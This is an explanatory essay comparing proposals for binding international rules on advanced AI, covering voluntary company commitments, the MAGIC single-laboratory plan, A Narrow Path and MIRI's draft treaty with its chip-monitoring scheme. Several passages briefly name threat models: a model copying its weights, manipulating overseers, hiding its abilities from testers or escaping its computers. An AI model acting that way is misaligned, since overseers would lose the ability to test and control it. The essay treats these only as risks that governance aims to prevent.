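# Safety advocates' proposals for binding international rules on advanced AI

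## What multistakeholder forums do, and why safety advocates want binding rules

In multistakeholder governance, companies, technical experts, civil society groups and governments make rules together, usually by consensus and without legal force. This approach developed with the internet, and governments and companies have since applied much of it to artificial intelligence (AI). Most of their international agreements on the safety of advanced AI are voluntary commitments, public promises that no one can legally enforce. Some AI safety advocates think such commitments cannot prevent a catastrophe. They want a binding regime, meaning treaty obligations on states and bodies to check and enforce them. Since 2023 they have published several designs, ranging from one international laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced models to a short list of forbidden uses and behaviours.

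Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary by author. Superintelligence means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Both are hard to test for, so many proposals instead regulate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP for a narrow treaty, together with evidence that a model's abilities go well beyond those of earlier models. He warns that any fixed number will track capability less well as algorithms improve.

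### Three internet bodies

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates the domain name system, the directory that turns a name like example.org into a numerical address. Registries, businesses, user groups and engineers draft its policies. Governments advise through their own committee, but ICANN's board makes the decisions. ICANN has some power because the registries that run domains such as .org work under contract with it and can lose the contract.

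The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards, including the ones that let browsers and websites exchange data. It has no formal members, and anyone can join its mailing lists. It doesn't vote. Instead, the chair of a working group looks for "rough consensus", meaning the group has dealt with every serious objection, even if some objectors are still unhappy. Adopting the standards is voluntary.

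Officials, companies and campaigners debate at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which the United Nations has convened every year since 2006. The forum makes no decisions, but participants take what they learn back to the institutions that make them.

These arrangements worked because nearly everyone gains from compatible standards. A company that ignores the web's standards ends up with a browser that can't load web pages, so nobody else has to penalize it. ICANN's contracts matter for a similar reason, because almost every network uses the same master directory and most internet users can't reach the domains of a registry outside it. Voluntary adoption is slower where the private gain is weaker. The IETF published a replacement for the internet's original address format in the 1990s, but a large share of traffic still uses the old one.

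An AI developer that skips a safety test still has a working model, and probably has it sooner than its rivals.

### The Seoul commitments and what became of them

The main AI counterpart dates from 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signer promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and the companies undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risks below them. But each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

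Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which the nonprofit evaluator METR updated that month. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among those without one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. None of the three Chinese signers had published a framework, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also records.

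The twelve published frameworks scored poorly when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for a young field, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that copied the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Because at least one company already promises each of those things, infeasibility can't fully explain the low scores. Most of the companies also used phrases like "may consider" for big decisions such as a pause. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry.

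The promise to pause has fared worst. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first such framework and the model for many others, implied that the company would stop development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer implies this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, lays out the company's reasoning. The total risk depends on every frontier developer, so one that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures.

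Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked Anthropic's policy change but came to accept it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports, and an escape clause had already made the old promise conditional. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but say Anthropic should push harder for regulation if collective action is the real problem.

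Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), no company scored above D+ for "existential safety", and six of nine got an F. The institute is an interested party and the grades are matters of judgement, but Anthropic has publicly described its own change.

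### The White House accord and the Paris Call

More voluntary agreements followed in the autumn of 2026. In September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the labs are now to hire outside auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

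The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, is closer to the internet model because states, companies and civil society groups endorsed one text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The call was open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra states, though not the missing company. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did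 not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

The signers agreed to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which goes further than promising to test before release. But the declaration sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Everyone promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the strength of that promise depends on those standards. The Dutch copy lists "verification" among the urgent priorities, a word missing from the same sentence in the Canadian copy, but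 it includes no procedure for signers to check on one another. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacks teeth.

### The argument for binding rules

The advocates' case begins with competition. A developer that delays a model to make it safer loses customers and investment, while everyone shares the benefit. Supporters of an international agreement call the result a "race to the bottom" in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This claim is convenient for companies, but it is also what one would expect to hear from them if the advocates were right.

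A careless ladder manufacturer mostly injures its own customers, but harm from advanced AI can also cross borders. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that people anywhere can use a model over the internet or copy it, and that a pathogen designed with AI in one country can be released in another. One country's strict rules therefore protect it only partly. If the worst case is a pandemic or a system that escapes human control, a single country that refuses to adopt such rules can expose everyone to it.

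Advocates also argue that rules must come before a serious accident, because there may be no chance to correct mistakes afterward. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. Stelling and colleagues give reasons why that approach may fail for AI: some harms could be global or permanent, capabilities can jump before safeguards exist, and a system might hide what it can do from the people testing it. Fines and lawsuits are little use after an irreversible loss of control. The designers of the MAGIC consortium go further and object to testing models only after training, when the dangerous system already exists.

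This step is more open to challenge than the others because it assumes that catastrophe could come without smaller accidents as warning, and requires people to write good rules before they have seen the failure. Anthropic (2026) found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models came close to a threshold, and its tests couldn't determine whether they had passed it. A treaty with capability thresholds would have the same problem, and governments would argue over whether a model had passed one.

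Advocates also worry about companies' role in writing the rules. The Seoul signers choose their own danger thresholds, and Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that corporate leaders took part throughout that summer's AI governance meetings. When a text needs the agreement of the companies it will constrain, any of them can hold out for softer wording. A phrase like "where appropriate" doesn't prove that this happened in Paris, because diplomats also use such wording without pressure from companies.

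Finally, some enforcement powers belong to states. A group of companies can't inspect a rival's data centre against its will, stop a shipment of chips or penalise an outsider. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries, leaving national regulators to deal with firms. Member states would refuse imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Certification could require a country to enforce these restrictions. Chips are probably AI's closest equivalent to ICANN's master directory, because nobody builds a frontier model without them and their supply chain is highly concentrated. Governments set the export controls on them.

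### An illustrative calculation

To illustrate the holdout problem with hypothetical numbers, suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that all ten get through a year safely is 0.98^10, or about 0.82, so the joint risk is about 18% a year. If nine of them voluntarily stop, the risk falls to 2% a year. But if the tenth carries on for ten years, the risk over the decade is also about 18%.

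If nobody had stopped, the risk over the decade would have been 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Advocates will focus on the 18% that remains, but cutting the risk that much without a treaty would be a major success, and it would contradict the claim that voluntary restraint is worthless.

The example assumes that the risks are independent and constant, that a developer who stops poses no risk, and that the tenth doesn't react, so its results may not hold where these assumptions fail. If customers and researchers moved to the tenth developer and its yearly risk doubled to 4%, the ten-year risk would rise to about 34%. With no one left to race, the tenth might instead take more care. The independence assumption matters even more. If the danger comes from one flaw common to all ten developers' models, so that either all of them fail or none does, the joint risk is only 2% a year to begin with, and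 the nine don't reduce it by stopping.

A treaty has the same problem if the tenth developer's government refuses to join. Legally binding the other nine doesn't constrain that developer, which is why Trager and colleagues put so much weight on trade restrictions against countries outside the treaty. Those restrictions would work poorly against a country with its own chips and a large home market.

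### The case for multistakeholder processes

Defenders of open processes can point out that companies hold much of the knowledge of what frontier models can do, and that rules written without it will probably be poorly targeted. Voluntary agreements are also fast. The Seoul commitments came six months after the first AI safety summit, and they included American, Chinese and Emirati companies, a breadth that treaty negotiators would welcome. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield praised them for leaving room to change as the technology does.

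Voluntary promises can also become law. Anthropic says frameworks like its own informed legislation in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. California's law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

Open forums can restrain governments. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains, and ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. A body run by states that were at war or allied with one side would have found it much harder to refuse. An agency with the power to enter data centres and halt research would likewise tempt its members to use it against rivals. Trager and colleagues warn that states might use inspections to gain access to a leading laboratory's technology.

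The advocates have a fairly convincing answer on expertise, which is that engineers and companies can advise on a rule without having to consent to it. On speed, they can reply that companies signed the Seoul commitments quickly but were slow to carry them out, with eight of twenty lacking a framework well after the deadline. Their answer on the abuse of state power is weaker. The design by Trager and colleagues leaves inspection mainly to domestic regulators and reserves board seats for technical experts and civil society. This would help, but no one has tried such a board on a technology that governments consider vital to their security. Neither side has a good record of giving everyone a voice. Stauffacher cites a UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major AI governance initiatives.

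Stauffacher proposes a treaty that would cover only loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Test methods, incident reports and model documentation would stay voluntary, because everyone is worse off when practices in these areas diverge. The IETF is based on the same reasoning, which still holds for these parts of AI.

Few advocates would object to that division. They explicitly complain about voluntary commitments, because companies can water them down and no one can punish a breach. Criticism of multistakeholder forums is harder to find in their writing and mostly has to be inferred from their worry about companies helping to set their own limits. What they do often suggests that they accept such forums. The essay on the OECD's site favours a mixture of treaties and non-binding norms, and the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines use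 multistakeholder workshops to develop their proposals. When the Seoul companies signed in 2024, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge and said, in the UK government's release, that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Two and a half years later LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation, endorsed the Paris Call.

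## The MAGIC proposal for a single international AI developer

In October 2023, a few weeks before the UK hosted the first AI safety summit, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that states create one international laboratory by treaty and forbid anyone else to develop advanced AI. At the time, Andrea Miotti worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company. He now leads the campaign group ControlAI.

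The MAGIC proposal objects to testing only finished models, arguing that a model's abilities can grow quickly during training. It notes that governments restrict biological weapons without waiting for someone to build them. It calls for constant oversight of each training run and the means to abort it if dangerous abilities appear.

The MAGIC proposal includes little detail on how a half-trained model could do harm, but Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives some examples in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. A powerful enough model might copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside computers, manipulate its overseers, or speed up AI research beyond what people can monitor. Such harm has become more plausible since 2023 because developers now train models partly by letting them run code and use tools.

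But this argument only supports inspecting models during training. Governments could put inspectors in several competing laboratories and order each one to stop at set checkpoints. The case for a monopoly also depends on the argument about competition, which is that a laboratory without rivals can take as long as safety requires.

### How MAGIC would work

Under the proposal, MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. To make it exclusive, member states would order cloud companies to block training runs above a set amount of compute, and would verify one another's enforcement. According to the proposal, this needs no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they host. That seems too optimistic, because Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, so each of them would be enforcing the rule against itself.

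In the longer run, members would also keep a directory of AI chips. They would refuse to export the chips, their designs or the machines that make them to any state that stayed outside the treaty or broke it. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a follow-up paper, adds sanctions and a "kill switch" that officials could use to halt a training run or withdraw a released model. They would rehearse using it every few months, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Neither paper sets a penalty for a company that breaks the ban.

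MAGIC's researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and look for designs that are easier to interpret and have predictable limits. Once they had a provably safe model that matched existing abilities, they would slowly extend it. If they couldn't prove safety, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial evidence that safer designs work. One of their examples, a system that imitates human-like reasoning so that its limits are predictable, was Conjecture's own research programme. They also worry that a method for getting more ability out of a small model could make the largest models much stronger if it leaked, so MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

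Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The most sensitive computers would have no internet connection. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison for revealing secrets, and they couldn't take similar jobs after leaving. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. It's a poor example, because Soviet spies inside the project passed bomb designs to Moscow, and MAGIC would most need to prevent theft by rival states. The paper also accepts that secrecy and centralisation could slow safety research, since several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress. It suggests an alternative network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, though this would be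 harder to secure and control.

Any country could join MAGIC and share the benefits, starting with narrow scientific systems such as successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. If MAGIC later learned to control general-purpose AI, members would share the economic gains too. But secrets are harder to keep when more countries send staff. The proposal would therefore let every country take part in the moratorium but admit only a vetted group to the most advanced research. A small state would give up the right to build advanced AI in return for medicines and income, and might have nobody inside the laboratory to tell it what was happening there. That could still be a good bargain for a country with no prospect of building a frontier model. It's a much worse one for the United States or China, and the plan can't work without them.

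### The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP

The paper suggests two compute thresholds. A training run above the lower one, the Frontier Threshold, would face close monitoring, reporting duties and regular audits by the national government. Training above the higher one, the Horizon Threshold, would be illegal by default. The paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP for the ban and gives no figure for the lower threshold.

Miotti's follow-up keeps the two tiers under different names and makes the lower one stricter. Between the thresholds, a developer would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Miotti admits that experts don't yet know how to show this. A strict regulator might therefore approve nothing, which would in practice extend the ban down to the lower threshold.

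A common rule of thumb gives a sense of what the cap means: training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens:

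6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 20% over the cap. A model with 8 billion parameters could train on ten times as much text, 20 trillion tokens, and stay just under the cap, at 9.6 × 10²³. Under the proposal, MAGIC is expected to lower the cap as training methods improve.

Miotti describes 10²⁴ FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT", but the best models had already passed it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sixteen times the cap, and that OpenAI's GPT-4, released seven months before the MAGIC paper, took a similar amount. The proposal would have limited companies to less training compute than the leading models had already used, and MAGIC's own researchers would have started with models that nobody else could legally train.

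The gap has since widened. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is a hundred times the cap. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or five hundred times the cap. The MAGIC proposal says that most AI development could continue, and that is probably still true for specialised systems such as medical imaging. But if states adopted the same cap today, no company could legally train a replacement for any leading chatbot.

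A low cap also increases the number of organisations to monitor. At a realistic rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a thousand Nvidia H100s would train the 100-billion-parameter example model in about five weeks. The MAGIC paper cites an estimate that probably about 30 organisations in the world could gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model, but many more could rent a thousand.

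### Getting states to agree

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* sets aside the question of political feasibility. Its conclusion only sketches how the process could begin, with the United States and a few other countries that oversee most frontier development imposing national moratoria and then building a treaty on them.

Miotti proposed a timetable in which one major country would cap training compute, a second summit six months after the UK one would consider a treaty, and most of the major AI powers would sign within a year. The second summit took place on schedule in Seoul but produced only voluntary commitments from companies. Miotti had already called voluntary measures that leave companies to govern themselves an "insufficient" result.

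In the 2023 TIME article *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, Miotti compared MAGIC with CERN, the European physics laboratory, and with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Neither is a very close match, because CERN has no legal monopoly on particle physics and the IAEA inspects nuclear plants that others run. A better precedent is probably the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and it failed.

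### Concentration of power

If MAGIC worked as intended, it would control the world's most powerful technology and have no competitors. A corrupt director, a dominant member state or a single bad mistake could then harm everyone, and no rival laboratory could expose the problem or offer an alternative.

The MAGIC paper addresses the concentration of power only indirectly. It says that a small group of companies already controls frontier AI, and that most countries would have more influence inside MAGIC than they have now. But membership is a weak check unless members can vote, and the paper includes no voting rules or procedure for removing the leadership.

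Hastings-Woodhouse is much more specific about a centralised project under the US government. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to refuse new training runs, staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and employees could dissent anonymously through a representative. MAGIC could copy most of this, but the board's authority would come from Congress, and an international laboratory has no legislature above it.

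Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, make a fuller case against centralisation in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Competing developers have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell their best systems to stay in business. A single project could promise to be open and to license its models widely, but it could break those promises without losing customers to a rival. The researchers' best guess is that one Western project would be "probably net bad", though they are very unsure.

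Their case only partly applies to MAGIC. They expect a Western project to make China race harder, whereas MAGIC is supposed to include China. The worry about power is greater for a global laboratory, because a Western monopoly would at least have Chinese competitors. The researchers couldn't tell whether centralising would make theft more or less likely, since a single project has fewer systems to guard but is a more tempting target.

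In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that if AGI led very quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it could become a de facto world government. They would rather have several governments in charge than one, because the others could resist a member that turned authoritarian. But they note that outsiders would find a consortium harder to restrain than a single country, since it would have more military power and might control the whole chip supply chain. A fully global MAGIC would have no outsiders, so its internal rules would have to provide every safeguard.

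### Later designs for a joint project

MacAskill has drafted such rules for a smaller group of countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares a coalition of democracies that includes the United States with a project led by the United Nations. MacAskill thinks the coalition is more feasible, would make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and is less likely to stall in the Security Council. But the coalition would have less legitimacy, and China would be less likely to join, which could lead to a race or a conflict. MAGIC is closer to the UN model because it is open to every country, although the MAGIC paper suggests that the United States and China might champion it.

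MacAskill's preferred version is an "Intelsat for AGI", after the international consortium that built a global satellite network. The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's cap. The project would hire existing companies to build AGI, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MAGIC is meant to avoid this kind of scaling. MacAskill accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner, in exchange for a lead big enough to allow pauses.

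The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not make them alone. These include enforcing the project's own agreements, which means the United States could block action against itself.

MacAskill's remedy is to give all the founders access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights. In the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill admits that the United States might reject the kill switches. A milder variant would let each founder destroy only its own share of the chips. MacAskill has also become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial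 incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments should run the project at all. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to companies under government regulation and selling their shares around the world, so that foreign governments and investors have a stake in the result. Bostrom expects a "CERN for AGI" to be slow to set up and very hard to protect from spies if its staff come from around the world. It would have a monopoly only if every capable state also agreed to a binding ban on rival projects, and he sees little sign of the political will for that. MAGIC includes such a ban, which makes the design coherent but no easier to negotiate. Bostrom adds that if states became willing to stop their own projects, they might also do so in favour of a widely owned company. He concedes that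 they might refuse, because a company based in the United States would still be subject to American law.

Miotti's emphasis has shifted from building advanced AI in one place to not building superintelligence. Miotti (2025) argues in *The AI Ban We Need* that no one knows how to control AI far more competent than any human, and ControlAI now campaigns to prohibit developing superintelligence.

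## A Narrow Path and the MIRI draft treaty against superintelligence

A year after the MAGIC paper, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* (2024), a longer plan that starts with national laws. The plan, which Miotti also helped write, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years and to leave the world stable afterward.

A Narrow Path sets out a plan in three phases. In Phase 0, countries immediately pass laws and set up regulators. In Phase 1, they create international institutions so that the ban doesn't collapse through rivalry between major powers or violations by a smaller group. These institutions include GUARD, a joint research project on making AI safe. In Phase 2, researchers would use the time gained by the ban to learn to measure intelligence properly and to build AI that is safe by design, so that people could eventually have very powerful AI and still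 control it. One early reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and access to its models to win over the industry, but this would also give GUARD a commercial reason to hurry.

### What Phase 0 would forbid

Phase 0 would ban superintelligence and two abilities that could lead to it or make it uncontrollable: escaping from the computers a system runs on, and improving other AI systems. Developers of the most powerful permitted models would need a licence, a requirement that would depend largely on training compute. Before releasing a model, they would also have to make a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe.

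A Narrow Path would let regulators stop a training run, revoke a licence or prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers are and be able to shut a model down. One reader of the plan worried that these companies would hesitate because a shutdown costs them money, and suggested letting regulators shut models down themselves and letting companies sue if they did so needlessly. ControlAI's longer-term answer is probably chips with built-in controls.

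The ban on AIs improving AIs drew the sharpest criticism. One critic thought that it would be too unpopular to pass, that a softened version would be too weak to be useful, and that the other restrictions already dealt with most of the danger. A member of the ControlAI team replied that the ban covers only "found systems", which developers find through mathematical optimisation. Code that people write by hand is exempt, so the ban would not affect most software.

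The critic then asked whether this definition includes ChatGPT. It seems to, because developers find a model's weights by gradient descent, which adjusts them a little at a time to reduce errors. Both sides have a point, since found systems are a small share of all software but nearly all of what people now call AI. The ban wouldn't stop someone from using ChatGPT to write a letter. But developers use language models to write training code, generate training data and grade other models' answers, and a strict reading would forbid all of this. A looser reading would have to distinguish helping a human researcher from improving an AI, which is hard when the researcher mostly approves what the model has written.

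### ControlAI's campaign for a ban

Under its Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI briefs lawmakers and asks them to publicly support a ban on superintelligence. More than 150 lawmakers in the UK and Canada have called for binding limits, up to a ban, according to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and the UK. The British government, however, says a ban isn't the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

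Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. Miotti argues that the treaty would be enforceable because so few companies supply the chips for frontier AI. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and Nvidia designs most of them. Large data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images.

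Within a few years, better algorithms and more efficient chips could make it possible to build superintelligence with equipment too small to monitor, so Miotti wants governments to act before then.

Miotti also argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building superintelligence. That's true only for governments that believe nobody could control it. A government that trusts its own engineers would expect superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage, and ControlAI devotes much of its campaign to changing that belief. Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker. No one has used them in war since 1945, as he says, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built them despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If advocates are right about superintelligence, a single country building it would be enough to cause the catastrophe they want to prevent.

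### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, has published the fullest legal text. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

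The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to prove how much compute a developer used.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others, and both would have to agree to any new action. A technical body would run the monitoring. Its director could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

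The draft treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cap as in the MAGIC proposal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit their code, give officials supervised access to their data and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site, so either country could block a medium-sized model anywhere in the treaty's territory. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could allow exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but no laboratory like MAGIC would have a general right to exceed the cap.

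The draft would let people keep using existing models, but would limit further training of them to 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models were already over the cap by mid-2025, and a recall would be impossible because anyone can download many of them.

### Finding the chips

Members would move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared sites open to inspection. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Companies would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors could watch power use, rerun a sample of declared jobs or require connections between chips to be so slow that the chips could run a model but not train a large one. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

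Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly a hidden cluster could reach the two limits. They assume lower-precision arithmetic, so their assumed rate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip is more than twice the rate in the earlier MAGIC example. The last column gives their targets for finding clusters of each size after the treaty takes effect.

| H100s in cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for finding it |
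|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

Intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips from their size and power use. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find clusters of 1,000, which is worrying because a cluster that size could exceed the cap in twelve days. They also propose using sales records, interviews with technicians and rewards for people who hand in chips. But they estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and official sales records won't show where those went.

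Article V gives members 120 days to move all their covered clusters into declared sites, but an appendix allows them two years to find the smallest ones. An honest government could therefore be in breach for most of those two years.

### A suspected data centre

Suppose Canada and Brazil have joined the treaty, and Canadian satellite images suggest that a Brazilian aluminium smelter has become a data centre. Smelters are a plausible disguise because they also need heavy power lines.

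Canada would send its concern to Brazil, the technical body's director and the Council. Brazil would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If Canada wasn't satisfied, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which would require the consent of the United States and China. Brazil would then have 24 hours to open the site, while officials watched it and searched vehicles leaving it. Canada and Brazil would both have to accept the inspectors. If they found a violation, the Council could demand closer monitoring, make Brazil give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

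The explanation and access periods alone take six days. In that time 100,000 chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, fifty times the cap. That's about a tenth of the estimated number used to train xAI's Grok 4, so with today's methods the delay probably wouldn't be disastrous. The delay would matter much more if someone had found a far more efficient way to train.

The procedure fails if the smelter is in China or the United States, since that country could veto the inspection. MIRI's earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book, avoids this by letting a simple majority of a fifteen-member council order an inspection. Five of the members are the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The later version is probably easier for the United States and China to sign, but it leaves them to check on each other mainly by spying.

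### Algorithmic progress and the research ban

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, which weakens a compute threshold over time. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²² after about 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 is roughly 100. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then train it in a week.

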